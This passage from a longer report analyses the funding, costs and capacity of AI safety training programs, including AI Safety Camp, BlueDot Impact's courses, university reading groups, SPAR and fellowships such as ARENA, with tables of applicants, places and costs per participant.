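The organizers of the first camp worked as volunteers and raised about €13,700 from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a few individuals. For the next few years they relied on small grants and money left over from the previous camp. In 2020 they had raised $40,014 for a camp in Toronto, but the pandemic forced them to hold it online, which cost $11,162. They received no new funding for the fifth camp and ran it on the savings. In 2021 they received $85,000 from the Long-Term Future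 Fund and $35,000 from another funder.

The camp then received grants funded by FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The organizers froze $255,000 in case they had to return it, and they didn't pay the stipends they had committed to for the seventh edition. In June 2023 they froze a year's salary for three staff, and their operations coordinator left. Linsefors and Ellen ran the ninth edition unpaid. The camp still had $99,000, but the grantmaker had reserved it for participants' stipends, so they couldn't use it for salaries.

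In early 2024, the camp needed donations to continue. One alumnus, Lucius Bushnaq, had given €5,000, and five other donors had offered $7,000 through Manifund, a crowdfunding site, which would return their money if the total there didn't reach $28,000. After asking for a two-week extension, the organizers raised $65,500 on the site, which Linsefors described as just enough to pay the two of them for one more edition. They also received $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The next appeal, for the eleventh edition, raised $45,115 from 24 donations, which averaged about $1,900 and included some as small as $10.

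Larger funders had reasons other than a shortage of money to decline. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote that he had looked at the proposed leads and their projects and was unexcited by almost all of them. He thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps but found the new leads much worse, so he wasn't willing to rely on the camp's past results. Bushnaq, who did rely on them, had entered the field through the sixth edition, had met many colleagues who also started at the camp, and thought the usual donors had repeatedly misjudged it. Linsefors accepted that any one evaluator would find many of the projects weak. The camp takes any project that meets a minimum standard, and she expected evaluators to disagree about which ones were good.

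### The price of an extra project

In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen told donors in early 2025 how many projects the camp could host at four levels of funding. These figures are useful because programs rarely publish the cost of adding a place.

| Money raised | Projects | What it pays for | Cost per extra project |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 | A basic income for two organizers, without a full edition | — |
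| $40,000 | 25 | A full edition with two organizers | $1,667 |
| $70,000 | 35 | A third organizer | $3,000 |
| $300,000 | 40 | Stipends for participants | $46,000 |

The step from 25 to 35 projects gives the clearest price:

($70,000 − $40,000) / (35 − 25) = $3,000 per extra project

A third organizer would cost $30,000 and open about 60 part-time places at the camp, or about $500 per place, based on the tenth edition's project size of about six people including the lead. MATS spends roughly $30,000 on stipend and computing for a single fellow.

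The $46,000 in the last row is misleading as a price for a project, because the money pays stipends across the whole camp. Leads get $1,500 and team members $1,000, plus 9% for administration. With 40 leads and about 150 team members, that comes to almost exactly the $230,000 between the last two levels. Ellen expected the five extra projects to be possible because paid participants would need less of the organizers' time. A fairer price for one more project with a lead and five team members, all with stipends, is:

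$3,000 + 1.09 × ($1,500 + 5 × $1,000) ≈ $10,100

Even the figure of $3,000 per extra project assumes low pay for organizers. At the $40,000 level, $21,000 left over from earlier camps would bring the total to $61,000, or $30,500 for each of two organizers. The organizers' normal rate in an earlier budget was $7,000 a month. At that rate, a third organizer would cost $42,000 for six months, and each extra project would cost $4,200. For the twelfth edition, Ellen estimated basic costs at up to $126,000, about twice the $61,000, though this includes up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing.

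The number of projects has followed the number of proposals more closely than the number of paid staff, which suggests that money may not be the main limit on the camp's size. The camp accepted 14 of 22 applicants to lead projects in the eighth edition, 24 of 40 in the ninth and 31 of 51 in the tenth. For the eleventh, Kralisch accepted 19 of 31 proposals, according to AI Safety Camp's fundraising page. All four rates are between 60% and 64%. If the organizers had been filling a fixed number of slots, the rate should have dropped as proposals more than doubled between the eighth and tenth editions.

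The record also gives little support to the estimate that each additional organizer adds ten projects. Two unpaid organizers hosted 29 projects in 2024, and three hosted 31 in 2025, though the third may have improved the projects or made the work bearable.

More staff could still lead to more projects indirectly. Linsefors called individual feedback on proposals the camp's biggest bottleneck, and a third organizer with time to help might make some rejected proposals acceptable. But the organizers reported, in comments on the AI Safety Camp appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, that they spent more than half their time on general communications and logistics.

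Funding therefore seems to determine whether an edition happens, while the number of acceptable proposals strongly affects its size. Applicants for team places are not scarce, and the tenth edition turned away 245 of them. Applications had risen 74% in a year, but the number of projects rose only 7%. Larger teams absorbed part of the difference, with the average growing from 4.2 members to 5.0.

The eleventh edition is a rough test of Ellen's prices. The camp raised slightly more than the $40,000 level, at which he had promised 25 projects, and hosted 27 to 29 with two organizers. The test is only rough because the camp also raised $20,000 through another site and expected matching money, some of it for salaries.

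### More participants on less money

Between the eighth and ninth editions, the number of team members almost doubled, even though money for staff ran out and the organizers worked for free. The camp's spending tripled that year, from $31,433 to $93,760, because the organizers still had the money reserved for stipends.

In a budget for a minimal edition, the organizers put two people's salaries for four months at $56,000, which gives a rough price for their unpaid work. Adding this to the ninth edition's spending brings the cost to about $150,000, or roughly $1,000 per participant, instead of the $770 in the camp's statistics. That is still cheap, but the camp cannot count on two people donating that much work every year. Linsefors stepped down after the tenth edition. She said she was tired of organizing and that this was normal for her after running the same event a few times, so money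 may not have been the reason.

The online format also removed costs that used to grow with each participant. The first camp housed and fed 20 people and spent €579 on each. The ninth edition spent $160 in total on operations, all of it for software, and everything else on stipends. The leads also select and supervise their own teams, so they do most of the work of adding a team. The camp had six organizers for 20 participants in 2018 and two for more than 150 in 2024.

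### What a camp place is worth

Participants' ratings show little sign that quality fell as the camp grew. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 4.16 in the fifth edition, with 22 participants, and 4.05 in the ninth, with 122 team members. Ratings of how productive people had been rose slightly, from 3.32 to 3.48. The lower response rate in the ninth edition weakens the comparison. Nearly everyone in the fifth edition returned the form (19 people), but only 44 people did in the ninth, and unhappy participants may be less likely to answer.

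Participants' average rating of how likely they were to contact someone from another team for help fell from 3.28 out of 5 in the fourth edition to 2.50 in the eighth and ninth. Larger online editions seem to give people a team but not much of a wider network. Leech, who valued the camp mainly for the encouragement it gave him, guessed that this benefit works 20 times better in person.

Lighter supervision may have mattered less. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* reports that participants in the early editions got surprisingly little out of their mentors, most of whom gave occasional advice and comments on the final report. A less experienced lead who works on the project every week could easily provide more guidance. Habryka's objection, though, was about whether the leads had chosen research worth doing, which satisfaction ratings don't measure.

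Adding up camp places is a reasonable way to count how many people got to try a project, but they shouldn't be added to MATS places as if the two were equivalent. In 2025 the camp had 187 participants, nearly twice the 98 fellows in MATS's summer cohort. But camp participants work about 10 hours a week for three months, or around 130 hours, while MATS fellows work full-time for ten weeks, or about 400 hours. The camp therefore provided about 24,000 hours in total, while a MATS cohort of 98 would provide about 39,000, or about 60% more.

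## Introductory courses and university reading groups

An introductory course can add places more cheaply than AI Safety Camp or MATS because it doesn't need anyone to lead research. Participants meet weekly in small groups, with a facilitator who keeps the conversation going and fills in background. *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (Ngo, 2021) describes the forerunner of BlueDot Impact's courses. That program had eight weeks of readings, 90 minutes of discussion a week in groups of four to six people with similar technical knowledge, and a final project.

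### Facilitators and staff time

Facilitators don't need to be experienced researchers. In summer 2021 the course had 28 facilitators. The organizers classed 24 of them as having either an undergraduate background in computer science or machine-learning skills without a doctorate, and offered the facilitators an hour of training. MATS, by contrast, turned down more than half of its mentor applicants in winter 2024–25.

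Organizers can also recruit facilitators from a course's graduates. All ten participants in the first round, in early 2021, led local AI safety groups, and the organizers were training them to facilitate later rounds. The second round had six participants per facilitator, so the organizers could have found the extra facilitators for a third round twice as large by recruiting one in six of the second round's graduates.

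The number of places equals the number of facilitators times the groups each one runs times the people in each group, and BlueDot Impact has raised all three. Its *Who we are*, from early 2024, describes hiring Teaching Fellows on short contracts to run five to ten groups each. BlueDot now puts about eight people in a group, so one Teaching Fellow can serve 40 to 80 people.

For years, the number of facilitators still limited intake. In 2022 the organizers messaged people they knew at the last minute to ask them to take a group. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, writes that the number of places had usually been limited by the number of facilitators, and was again for the March 2024 course. Capacity was less constrained than at MATS, but intake still doesn't reflect demand alone.

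The early 2022 course cost £440 per student, a small fraction of the cost of a MATS place. Facilitators could claim £800, or £133 to £160 per student in groups of five or six, which was about a third of the cost. The course also took a lot of staff time. Two people spent two weeks reading 450 applications, and one person then worked full-time on logistics for three months. BlueDot later automated most of this work, and by 2024 course logistics took about a fifth of one person's time.

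### From a Cambridge reading group to BlueDot Impact

In 2020, the AI safety discussion group in Cambridge picked a paper or blog post for each meeting. Newcomers often lacked the background to follow the discussion and didn't come back, while people who knew the field learned little. Richard Ngo offered to write a structured curriculum, and EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism organization, tested it on the ten group leaders.

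Dewi Erwan, who ran the course, expected about 50 applications when he opened it to everyone in May 2021 but received more than 250. He thought lockdowns might partly explain the high number, since many people were looking for things to do online. The organizers also had funding to send every applicant a free book, which may have attracted a few people who didn't much want the course.

BlueDot Impact took over the courses after its founding in August 2022. According to *Announcing BlueDot Impact*, one aim was to form a team that could keep running and improving them over the long term. BlueDot added courses on governance and biosecurity in 2023. The yearly figures below come from its *About us* page, and a dash means BlueDot gives a figure only for participants.

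| Period | Applications | Participants | What the participant figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2021 | By invitation | 10 | Leaders of local groups |
| Summer 2021 | 258 or 268 | 168 | People accepted |
| Early 2022 | 450 | 342 | Offers for the alignment course |
| 2022 | — | 400 | Participants in BlueDot's first course |
| 2023 | — | 900 | People trained |
| 2024 | — | 3,500 | People trained |
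| By mid-2025 | — | About 5,000 | Running total |
| By April 2026 | — | Over 7,000 | Running total |
| By autumn 2026 | — | Over 10,000 | Running total |

The organizers gave both 258 and 268 as the number of applications for summer 2021, so the acceptance rate was 63% or 65%. It rose to 76% in early 2022, because offers doubled while applications grew by about 70%. Ngo gave lower figures for summer 2021, around 150 participants and 25 facilitators, possibly because he rounded or left out people who had dropped out.

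BlueDot's figure of 400 participants for 2022 doesn't match the 342 offers either. It may also include the governance track that ran alongside the alignment course that winter.

The 3,500 for 2024 could be a figure for that year or a running total. *About us* lists "over 10,000" under 2026 in the same way, and that is certainly a running total. If 900 and 3,500 are yearly figures, BlueDot had trained 4,800 people by the end of 2024 and only a few hundred more by mid-2025, when BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* put the total at about 5,000. If they are running totals, BlueDot trained 500 people in 2023, 2,600 in 2024 and around 1,500 in the first half of 2025, which is steadier growth. Neither reading fits *Who we are*, which claims over 2,000 graduates of the AI safety courses by early 2024. The yearly figures add up to 1,300 by then, and the running total would be 900.

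From 2022 to 2024, the number of people trained per year grew by an average factor of 3.0 a year if the figures are yearly and 2.5 if they are running totals. Places at MATS grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Either way, the comparison supports the idea that introductory courses can expand much faster than mentored research.

### People trained and people who finished

"People trained" could mean everyone who started a course or only those who finished it, and the difference is large. Of the 168 people accepted in summer 2021, around 120 attended at least three quarters of the discussions. In the June 2024 alignment course, 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a project, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 retro*. Participants needed a project to get a certificate, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course* that year, so counting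 certificates would have given half the number of participants.

*About us* says that over 10,000 people "have taken" the courses, which suggests that BlueDot counts participants whether or not they finished. The courses have also become shorter. The 2021 course took about five hours a week for seven weeks before the optional project, while BlueDot now offers courses of 25 to 40 hours that people can finish in a week. Someone trained in 2026 may have done about as much work as someone trained in 2021, but on a schedule that is much easier to fit around a job.

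BlueDot also has a free 90-minute introduction. In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot said it planned to train about 100,000 people a year by 2027 through an earlier version of the introduction. These people would far outnumber the course participants if both were counted in the same series. BlueDot appears to have excluded them so far, since it describes the 10,000 as people who took its group courses.

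### Whether applications grew 4.7 times a year

Kidd reported that Josh Landes, who works at BlueDot and writes for its blog, had told him BlueDot's applications were growing by a factor of 4.7 a year, compared with 70% a year for MATS. Kidd did not give a starting point, a period or a method for the BlueDot figure.

The rate can hardly have held since 2022. Starting from the 450 applications of early 2022, growth by a factor of 4.7 would give:

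2023: 450 × 4.7 ≈ 2,100

2024: 2,100 × 4.7 ≈ 9,900

2025: 9,900 × 4.7 ≈ 47,000

The first two results are believable because they imply that BlueDot accepted roughly a quarter to two fifths of applicants. The third result is not believable, because 47,000 applications would mean that BlueDot accepted about one applicant in twenty and was as selective as MATS, given that it trained roughly 1,700 to 2,600 people a year between the end of 2024 and April 2026, depending on how one reads the running totals. Landes was more likely describing a shorter period, perhaps the year up to September 2025.

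In 2024 BlueDot expected to run its alignment course every four months, and in 2025 it launched monthly courses. Going from three rounds a year to twelve would multiply yearly applications by four if each round attracted as many people as before. A 4.7-fold increase would then require only 18% more applicants per round (4.7 / 4 ≈ 1.18). Monthly rounds would split some of the same people between them, so the average round might well have become smaller. But they would also draw some applications from people who, under the old schedule, would have heard about the course just after a deadline and never come back.

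BlueDot also decided to rebuild its range of courses after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and planned a general course on AGI strategy followed by more specialized ones. BlueDot says most people now start with the general course and then specialize, so one person may submit two applications instead of the one they would have submitted for the old alignment course.

At the start of 2023, BlueDot did no marketing and relied on word of mouth. It bought LinkedIn advertisements for the March 2024 course, added Twitter, Reddit and two sites for software developers and tech workers for June, and began advertising on Facebook and Instagram for the next round. Jones reports that, according to early figures, the LinkedIn advertisements for June got at least ten times better results per dollar than those for March.

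BlueDot's website improvements in early 2024 probably mattered less. Clicks from Google searches rose by 174% afterwards, but only 8% of applicants for the March course had found it through a search. Even if the extra clicks had been as likely to lead to applications as the earlier ones, they would have raised the total number of applications by only about 5%.

About half of BlueDot's applications in March 2024 came through recommendations, including some from other training programs such as MATS. When applications to research fellowships rise but the number of places doesn't, those programs have more rejected applicants to refer to BlueDot. Some of BlueDot's growth may therefore come from people who had already applied to a fellowship.

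The factor of 4.7 therefore isn't comparable to MATS's 70%, which described a program that ran two rounds a year. BlueDot's figure probably reflects its expansion more than any change in how many people wanted to learn about AI safety. Applications to courses with flexible capacity are generally a weak measure of demand, because a course that expands quickly gets more applications by opening more rounds. Monthly counts of first-time applicants to the same course would avoid most of this problem, and BlueDot could presumably produce them from its records.

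### Whom the courses turned away

Even these courses rejected applicants from the start. In summer 2021, the organizers turned away 90 to 100 applicants because they didn't fit the target audience or there weren't enough facilitators. The application form asked vague, open-ended questions, and the organizers thought they had probably rejected good candidates who gave short answers. In early 2022, another 108 applications didn't lead to an offer.

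By 2024, BlueDot was rating applicants on a five-step scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". It usually accepted everyone rated "weak yes" or better, plus some of those rated "neutral". In the March course, 25% of participants had been rated "neutral". The number of facilitators limited the number of places, but BlueDot still seems to have had room for nearly everyone it clearly wanted. With a few more facilitators, it would mostly have accepted more people it was unsure about.

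Those ratings only weakly predicted who would do well. Facilitators singled out 11% of "strong yes" participants as especially promising, compared with 5% of the others, a statistically significant difference. But 14% of the "strong yes" group submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the rest, and their attendance was no better. Jones also finds that only 20% of strong participants had been rated "neutral", which he takes as a sign that the process has some predictive power. This comparison is partly circular, because anyone rated "strong yes" automatically counted as a strong participant. He later checked on a few rejected applicants and thought BlueDot should probably have accepted them.

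Acceptance rates depended heavily on how people had heard of the course. BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who came from LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field publishes, and 58% of those from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. It accepted 15% of those from the YouTube channel Rational Animations and 14% of those from paid advertisements. Suppose a course gets 1,000 applications by word of mouth and accepts 60%. If advertising brings in another 1,000 and the course accepts 14% of them, applications have doubled, but the number of people above the bar has risen by less than a quarter. (The few people BlueDot accepted from Rational Animations had the best attendance of any group, so a low acceptance rate doesn't mean that a source is worthless.)

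BlueDot Impact's *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that BlueDot considered charging participants up front but decided against it, so price did not keep anyone out. A free application for a free course is weaker evidence of how much someone wants a place than a day spent on a MATS application.

In-person programs for experienced people reach capacity sooner. Jacob reports in *Lateral Workshop applications* that the first round of a three-day workshop for professionals moving into AI safety drew over 700 applications. The organizers expanded the workshop and still rejected most applicants, including some top candidates they wanted but had no room for. So even a short program with no research mentors can turn away qualified people.

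### University groups

BlueDot favored professionals over undergraduates because undergraduates missed more sessions. In March 2024, undergraduates attended an average of 5.9 sessions and professionals 7.6. BlueDot had also admitted a few carefully chosen high school students as an experiment, and they attended 4.5 on average. Students are therefore underrepresented in BlueDot's numbers, and many take an introductory course at their own university instead.

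In early 2024, BlueDot estimated that over 100 local groups were running their own courses with its curricula. If each ran one discussion group of five to eight people, they would have had 500 to 800 participants at a time, close to the 900 BlueDot lists for all of 2023. The real number could be several times higher or lower, since some groups run many discussion groups at once and others skip a term. Even so, BlueDot's own count misses a large part of the demand for introductory courses.

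University courses are similar to BlueDot's. For early 2025, OAISI, the AI safety group at Oxford, offered six weekly two-hour sessions in groups of five to eight with a facilitator. Participants did all the reading during the sessions, so they didn't need to prepare. They spent the first three weeks on fundamentals and the last three on either technical work or governance. *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*, from the Cambridge group CAISH, describes a course of in-person workshops that are introductory at first and then in-depth.

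Both groups select people twice. OAISI chose its participants from those who applied and required them to be accepted again for the second half. CAISH lets people continue only if they attend the introductory workshops and complete the assignments satisfactorily, and it warns them that not everyone will continue. The number of people who start such a course therefore differs from the number allowed to finish it, so comparisons between universities need to use the same stage for each.

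Neither OAISI's notice nor CAISH's description gives the number of applicants, so they can't show whether student interest rose. That would take counts from the same groups for autumn 2022, spring 2023 and autumn 2023, the terms around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley would be the obvious places to start, and individual groups may well have the figures. Until someone compares them, growth at university groups is an open question, which BlueDot's growth can't answer. SERI's student research fellowships would need a separate count because, unlike reading groups, they depend on research mentors. The number of groups that Kairos or Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supports would show how widely the courses had spread, but it would be weak evidence of how many students applied.

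There is some indirect evidence that AI safety student groups have grown. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* explains that MATS advertised its summer 2023 cohort to these groups in particular because of "their recent growth". MATS recruits from them and was likely to notice if they were getting bigger. But it's unclear from the remark whether there were more groups or larger ones, or when the growth began.

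Term dates make changes in application and intake numbers hard to interpret. OAISI's course started in the second week of an eight-week term and lasted six weeks, so it could run only once a term. A student who became interested in the fourth week had to wait for the next round, perhaps until after the summer, and by then might have graduated or found something else to do. Autumn rounds also benefit from recruiting while new students are choosing which societies to join. Comparing one autumn with the next avoids this seasonal difference, but new students replace a quarter to a third of the undergraduates each year.

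Courses often lose places when their organizers graduate. Suppose four students at a university each facilitate two groups of six, for a total of 48 places. If two of them graduate in the summer and nobody replaces them, the course has 24 places in the autumn, however many people apply. Applications may fall too, because fewer organizers are putting up posters and speaking at events. Someone who saw only the totals for the two autumns could easily conclude that students had lost interest.

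New organizers may also redesign or rename a course, which interrupts the series of application numbers. OAISI ran a Strategy Fellowship in autumn 2024 and provisionally replaced it the next term with the six-week course, which had similar aims. A count of Strategy Fellowship applicants would stop after one term even if just as many students applied to its successor.

Where there is no strong local group, online courses compete for the same people. AI Safety Hungary ran one that attracted participants from around the world, including some whom BlueDot had rejected and others who had missed BlueDot's deadline. Monthly rounds should have mostly solved the problem of missed deadlines.

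## SPAR: remote projects with volunteer mentors

SPAR also started at universities. According to SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*, groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organized it and matched students around the world with advisers for guided projects. They took applications in two waves because some universities run on semesters and others on quarters. By the summer round, SPAR (2024) was inviting graduate students, academics and independent researchers to propose projects. Kairos announced in October 2024 that it was taking over the program, and it ran its first round in spring 2025.

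Each mentor proposes a project and picks the participants, whom SPAR calls mentees. Mentees work remotely for 5 to 20 hours a week over a three-month round. This adds up to roughly 65 to 260 hours, compared with about 130 at AI Safety Camp and 400 at MATS. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* invites everyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals and requires no research experience.

### Why extra places are cheap

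Mentees live at home and, as yeedrag notes, work unpaid, so SPAR avoids the two largest costs of a residential fellowship. On its earlier website, the organizers said they were looking into funding for participants but told applicants not to expect any that round.

When Kairos took over SPAR, the program expected most mentors to spend 2 to 12 hours a week, depending partly on how many mentees they wanted. With four mentees, that is between half an hour and three hours for each. In return, mentors get help with their own research and a chance to find long-term collaborators. SPAR typically accepts mentors with at least the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS scholar, so every MATS cohort adds possible SPAR mentors.

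The program has also needed few staff. Kairos had only three employees in January 2026, when it was also supporting university groups. In autumn 2025, Kairos had advertised a generalist post at $90,000 to $150,000 a year. If all three employees had earned the top of that range and worked only on SPAR, their salaries would have come to $450,000 a year. Spread over the roughly 700 mentees in the autumn 2025 and spring 2026 rounds, that is about $640 each, close to the $500 for an extra place at AI Safety Camp. (The estimate leaves out contractors and payroll taxes.)

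SPAR projects can apply for up to $30,000 for expenses such as computing. If all 130 projects in spring 2026 had received the full amount, the grants would have totaled $3.9 million, or almost $10,000 per mentee. Most projects presumably get far less, since Kairos (2026) describes SPAR as having a low marginal cost per participant. But with a new $50 million grant, Kairos plans to stop economizing on computing and to hire research managers to support less experienced mentors. The cost per mentee will therefore probably rise.

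### Projects, applicants and mentees by round

Most of the figures below come from calls for applications, including SPAR (2025), which advertised over 80 projects for the autumn. The figure for the spring 2026 intake comes from a job advertisement, Kairos's *SPAR Research Manager*, which gives over 400 mentees per round. This must refer to spring 2026, because the previous round had only 309 mentees. A dash means that no source gives the figure.

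| Round | Application window | Projects | Applicants | Mentees | Mentees / applicants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 15 Dec 2024 to 8 Jan 2025 | 46 | — | — | — | SPAR |
| Autumn 2025 | 27 July to 20 Aug 2025 | 80 | Probably 1,500 | 309 | About 21% | SPAR; Kairos |
| Spring 2026 | 17 Dec 2025 to 14 Jan 2026 | Over 130 | 2,400 | Over 400 | About 17% | SPAR; Kairos |
| Autumn 2026 | — | — | 6,000 | Over 500 (expected) | About 8% | Kairos |

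The figure of 1,500 applicants for autumn 2025 is uncertain. It comes from a forum comment in which Kairos, which runs SPAR, corrected someone else's number without mentioning the program or the round. Kairos probably posted the comment after a reminder from January 2026, because one copy of its profile includes the reminder but not the comment. Kairos also runs other programs, so the correction could be about one of those.

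If the figure of 1,500 applicants is about SPAR, autumn 2025 is the most likely round, because Kairos gives 2,400 and 6,000 applications for the two rounds after it. Spring 2025 is also possible because its applicant count is unknown, but it had only 46 projects. For autumn 2025, accepting 309 of 1,500 people would be a rate of 21%, and yeedrag, who applied in that round, puts the rate at around 18%. SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives acceptance rates for that round of 13% to 33%, depending on how many projects a person applied to. The overall rate must lie between those two, so there must have been between about 940 (309 / 0.33) and 2,380 (309 / 0.13) applicants. The figure of 1,500 is well within this range, so it is plausible for autumn 2025, but this doesn't prove that Kairos meant that round.

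The same rates suggest that the 1,500 are probably people rather than applications to individual projects. If they were project applications and each person filed an average of three, only 500 people would have applied and SPAR would have accepted 62% of them, far above its highest published rate. The 2,400 and 6,000 are probably people too, for the same reason.

On these figures, applicants rose by 60% from autumn 2025 to spring 2026 and by 150% from then to autumn 2026. Part of the second jump may be due to timing. In January, Kairos told applicants that there would probably be no other round until the autumn, so people who missed the deadline would have to wait about half a year (*Kairos's Quick takes*, 2026). The gap before the spring round was only four months. Comparing the two autumn rounds avoids most of this problem and shows that applicants quadrupled in a year. The number of mentees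 grew by a factor of only about 1.6 or 1.7.

Kairos reports that many more of the autumn 2026 applications seemed to be of lower quality and that high-quality ones grew "less rapidly" than the total, though it gives no numbers for either group. The fall in the acceptance rate from 17% to 8% therefore exaggerates how much harder it became for a strong applicant to get in.

The number of SPAR projects nearly tripled in the year to spring 2026, from 46 to over 130. The spring 2026 round had about 50% more projects than the round before, and SPAR says it did not lower its bar for mentors. It started accepting biosecurity projects that round, but only 11 were included, about a quarter of the increase over the previous round. Mentor numbers at MATS have also grown quickly, though MATS has to find funding for every fellow it assigns to a mentor.

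SPAR chooses its mentors before mentee applications open. For spring 2026, mentors got their decisions on 15 December and mentees could apply from 17 December, so a surge in mentee applications could not add projects to that round. Teams can still grow, because mentors decide how many people to take. SPAR expected to accept over 200 mentees in autumn 2025 and ended up with 309, almost four per project. Few programs would have enough money or housing to take 50% more people than planned.

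### Applying to more than one project

Applicants fill in a general form and then apply separately to each project that interests them. In autumn 2025, people who applied to more projects were more likely to get a place on at least one:

| Projects applied to | Acceptance rate | Rate if every application had the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 13% |
| 3–5 | 20% | 31% |
| 6–10 | 33% | 52% |

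The last column is a calculation, not SPAR data. If each application had an independent chance *p* of success, someone who filed *n* of them would get in with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If people who filed one or two applications averaged 1.5, their 13% acceptance rate implies a *p* of about 9% per application. Someone who filed four would then have a 31% chance of acceptance, and someone who filed eight would have a 52% chance. The actual rates are much lower, so extra applications seem to have helped less than this simple model predicts.

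There are several likely reasons. People probably apply first to the projects that suit them best, and they have less time for each form if they fill in eight. A weak background also hurts every application a person submits, so someone rejected from one project is more likely to be rejected from another, even if, as SPAR says, mentors evaluate each application independently.

However, the published rates may overstate the benefit of extra applications. People who file six may be more committed than people who file one, or have skills that more projects need, and they might have done better even with a single application. The same rates could arise even if extra applications had no effect. Suppose stronger applicants have a 40% chance of getting in and weaker applicants have a 10% chance, however many applications they file. If weaker applicants make up 90% of those who apply to one or two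 projects, 67% of those who apply to three to five, and 23% of those who apply to six to ten, the acceptance rates round to the published 13%, 20% and 33%.

The truth is almost certainly in between, since someone who applies to only one project can't get into any of the others. SPAR's advice to apply widely is sensible, but an applicant who goes from two applications to eight shouldn't expect to gain the full 20 percentage points. SPAR could estimate the real effect by comparing people whose general forms it rates about equally but who applied to different numbers of projects.

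The time it takes to apply varies by project. Yeedrag spent eight hours applying to five projects, two of which had no project-specific questions, and another hour on two interviews.

### Crowded projects and neglected ones

In autumn 2025, the most popular SPAR project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. If both had the average of about four places, the first would have had more than 60 applications per place and the second just over one. Projects with well-known mentors or organizations usually get more applications.

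A typical project was somewhere between these extremes. An overall acceptance rate of 21% implies that applicants applied to between 2.9 and 5.2 projects each on average, whatever the mix of the three groups in the table. With 1,500 applicants and 80 projects, the average project received between 54 and 98 applications, or roughly 14 to 25 for each place. The program as a whole had only about five applicants per place. Mentors see far more competition than this because the same people apply to several projects.

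Applicants can only fill places with mentors they applied to, so the total also doesn't show which projects have too few places. In the following example, two projects have four places each, nobody applies to both, and one in five applicants meets the mentor's standard.

| | Popular project | Neglected project | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 249 | 5 | 254 |
| Places | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 1 | 51 |
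| Places filled | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Qualified applicants turned away | 46 | 0 | 46 |

Three of the eight places would stay empty, even though there were 51 good applicants in total. The combined figure of 32 applications per place greatly overstates the shortage of places on the neglected project and understates it on the popular one.

Real mismatches may be milder. A project that needs an unusual skill might attract only five people because few others have it, and all five might be good. Mentors can cancel if they don't like their applicants, but apparently few did in autumn 2025, since Kairos advertised "80+" projects and still listed 80 afterward. Some mentors still seem to have had room. In January 2026, with 2,400 people applying, *Research program for AI risks* listed some projects as open until the 18th, four days after the deadline. This doesn't prove that those mentors lacked good candidates,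 but mentors who already had enough would have little reason to ask for more.

SPAR tries to spread applications more evenly by putting a "Fewer applications" badge on less competitive projects and letting applicants filter for them. It warns that these projects can fill up quickly once the badge attracts attention, which suggests that some applicants are willing to switch projects. Many applicants can't switch, because mentors often want specific expertise, such as economics or experience with fine-tuning models.

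Selection can also go wrong after a mentor has found a suitable person. SPAR initially rejected yeedrag from all five projects. The two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised and got in touch to ask what had happened. There had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and yeedrag got a place after talking to Kairos. It's unclear how often this happens, but applicants whose mentors don't follow up would count as rejected.

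Even with perfect matching, SPAR would turn away good people. It tells applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places and that the difference between those accepted and rejected can be small. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists a separate SPAR rejection letter for the "Top 10%". If that means the top tenth of rejected applicants, a round like spring 2026, with about 2,000 rejections, would have about 200 such applicants, half the number of mentees in that round. According to its earlier website, SPAR set no strict limit on team size, so popular mentors could take some of these people, but it advised mentors not to take more than they had time to supervise.

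## Other research fellowships and the total number of places

Most of the other programs are full-time and in person, and take 15 to 30 people at a time, while SPAR takes hundreds. Few publish their application numbers. The most complete record comes from ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches the machine-learning skills used in safety research. ARENA is a borderline fellowship because participants do their own projects only in the last week, but some of its graduates have gone on to MATS.

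The figures below come from the programs themselves, and a dash marks a missing one.

| Program and round | Application window | Applicants | Places | Places / applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | — | About 330 | 28 | 8.5% |
| ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | 6 to 21 June 2025 | About 280 | 27 | 9.6% |
| ARENA 7.0, winter 2026 | 30 Sept to 18 Oct 2025 | About 370 | 29 | 7.8% |
| ARENA 8.0, summer 2026 | 24 Feb to 8 March 2026 | 571 | 27 | 4.7% |
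| Pivotal, 2024 | — | — | 15 | — |
| Pivotal, 2025 | — | — | 38 | — |
| Pivotal, third quarter of 2026 | To 3 May 2026 | — | About 25 | "Typically around 3%" |
| ERA, one summer round | — | 631 | 31 | 4.9% |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, PhD fellowship 2026 | — | 240 | 14 | 5.8% |
| CBAI, spring 2026 | — | — | Up to 15 | — |
| Anthropic, since early 2025 | Rolling | — | Over 200 in total | — |

(CBAI is the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs a ten-week fellowship at Harvard Square.)

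Some ARENA participants applied in an earlier round than the one they attend. For the seventh round, ARENA selected 34 of about 370 applicants, nine of whom couldn't come, and added four people from earlier rounds. Counting only the 25 participants who applied for that round, rather than all 29, lowers the acceptance rate from 7.8% to 6.8%. Three of the four added people had probably deferred places from the sixth round. For the eighth round, ARENA reports 30 offers in one passage and 35 people selected in another. The 35 fits the other figures better, because eight of those selected couldn't attend and 27 started.

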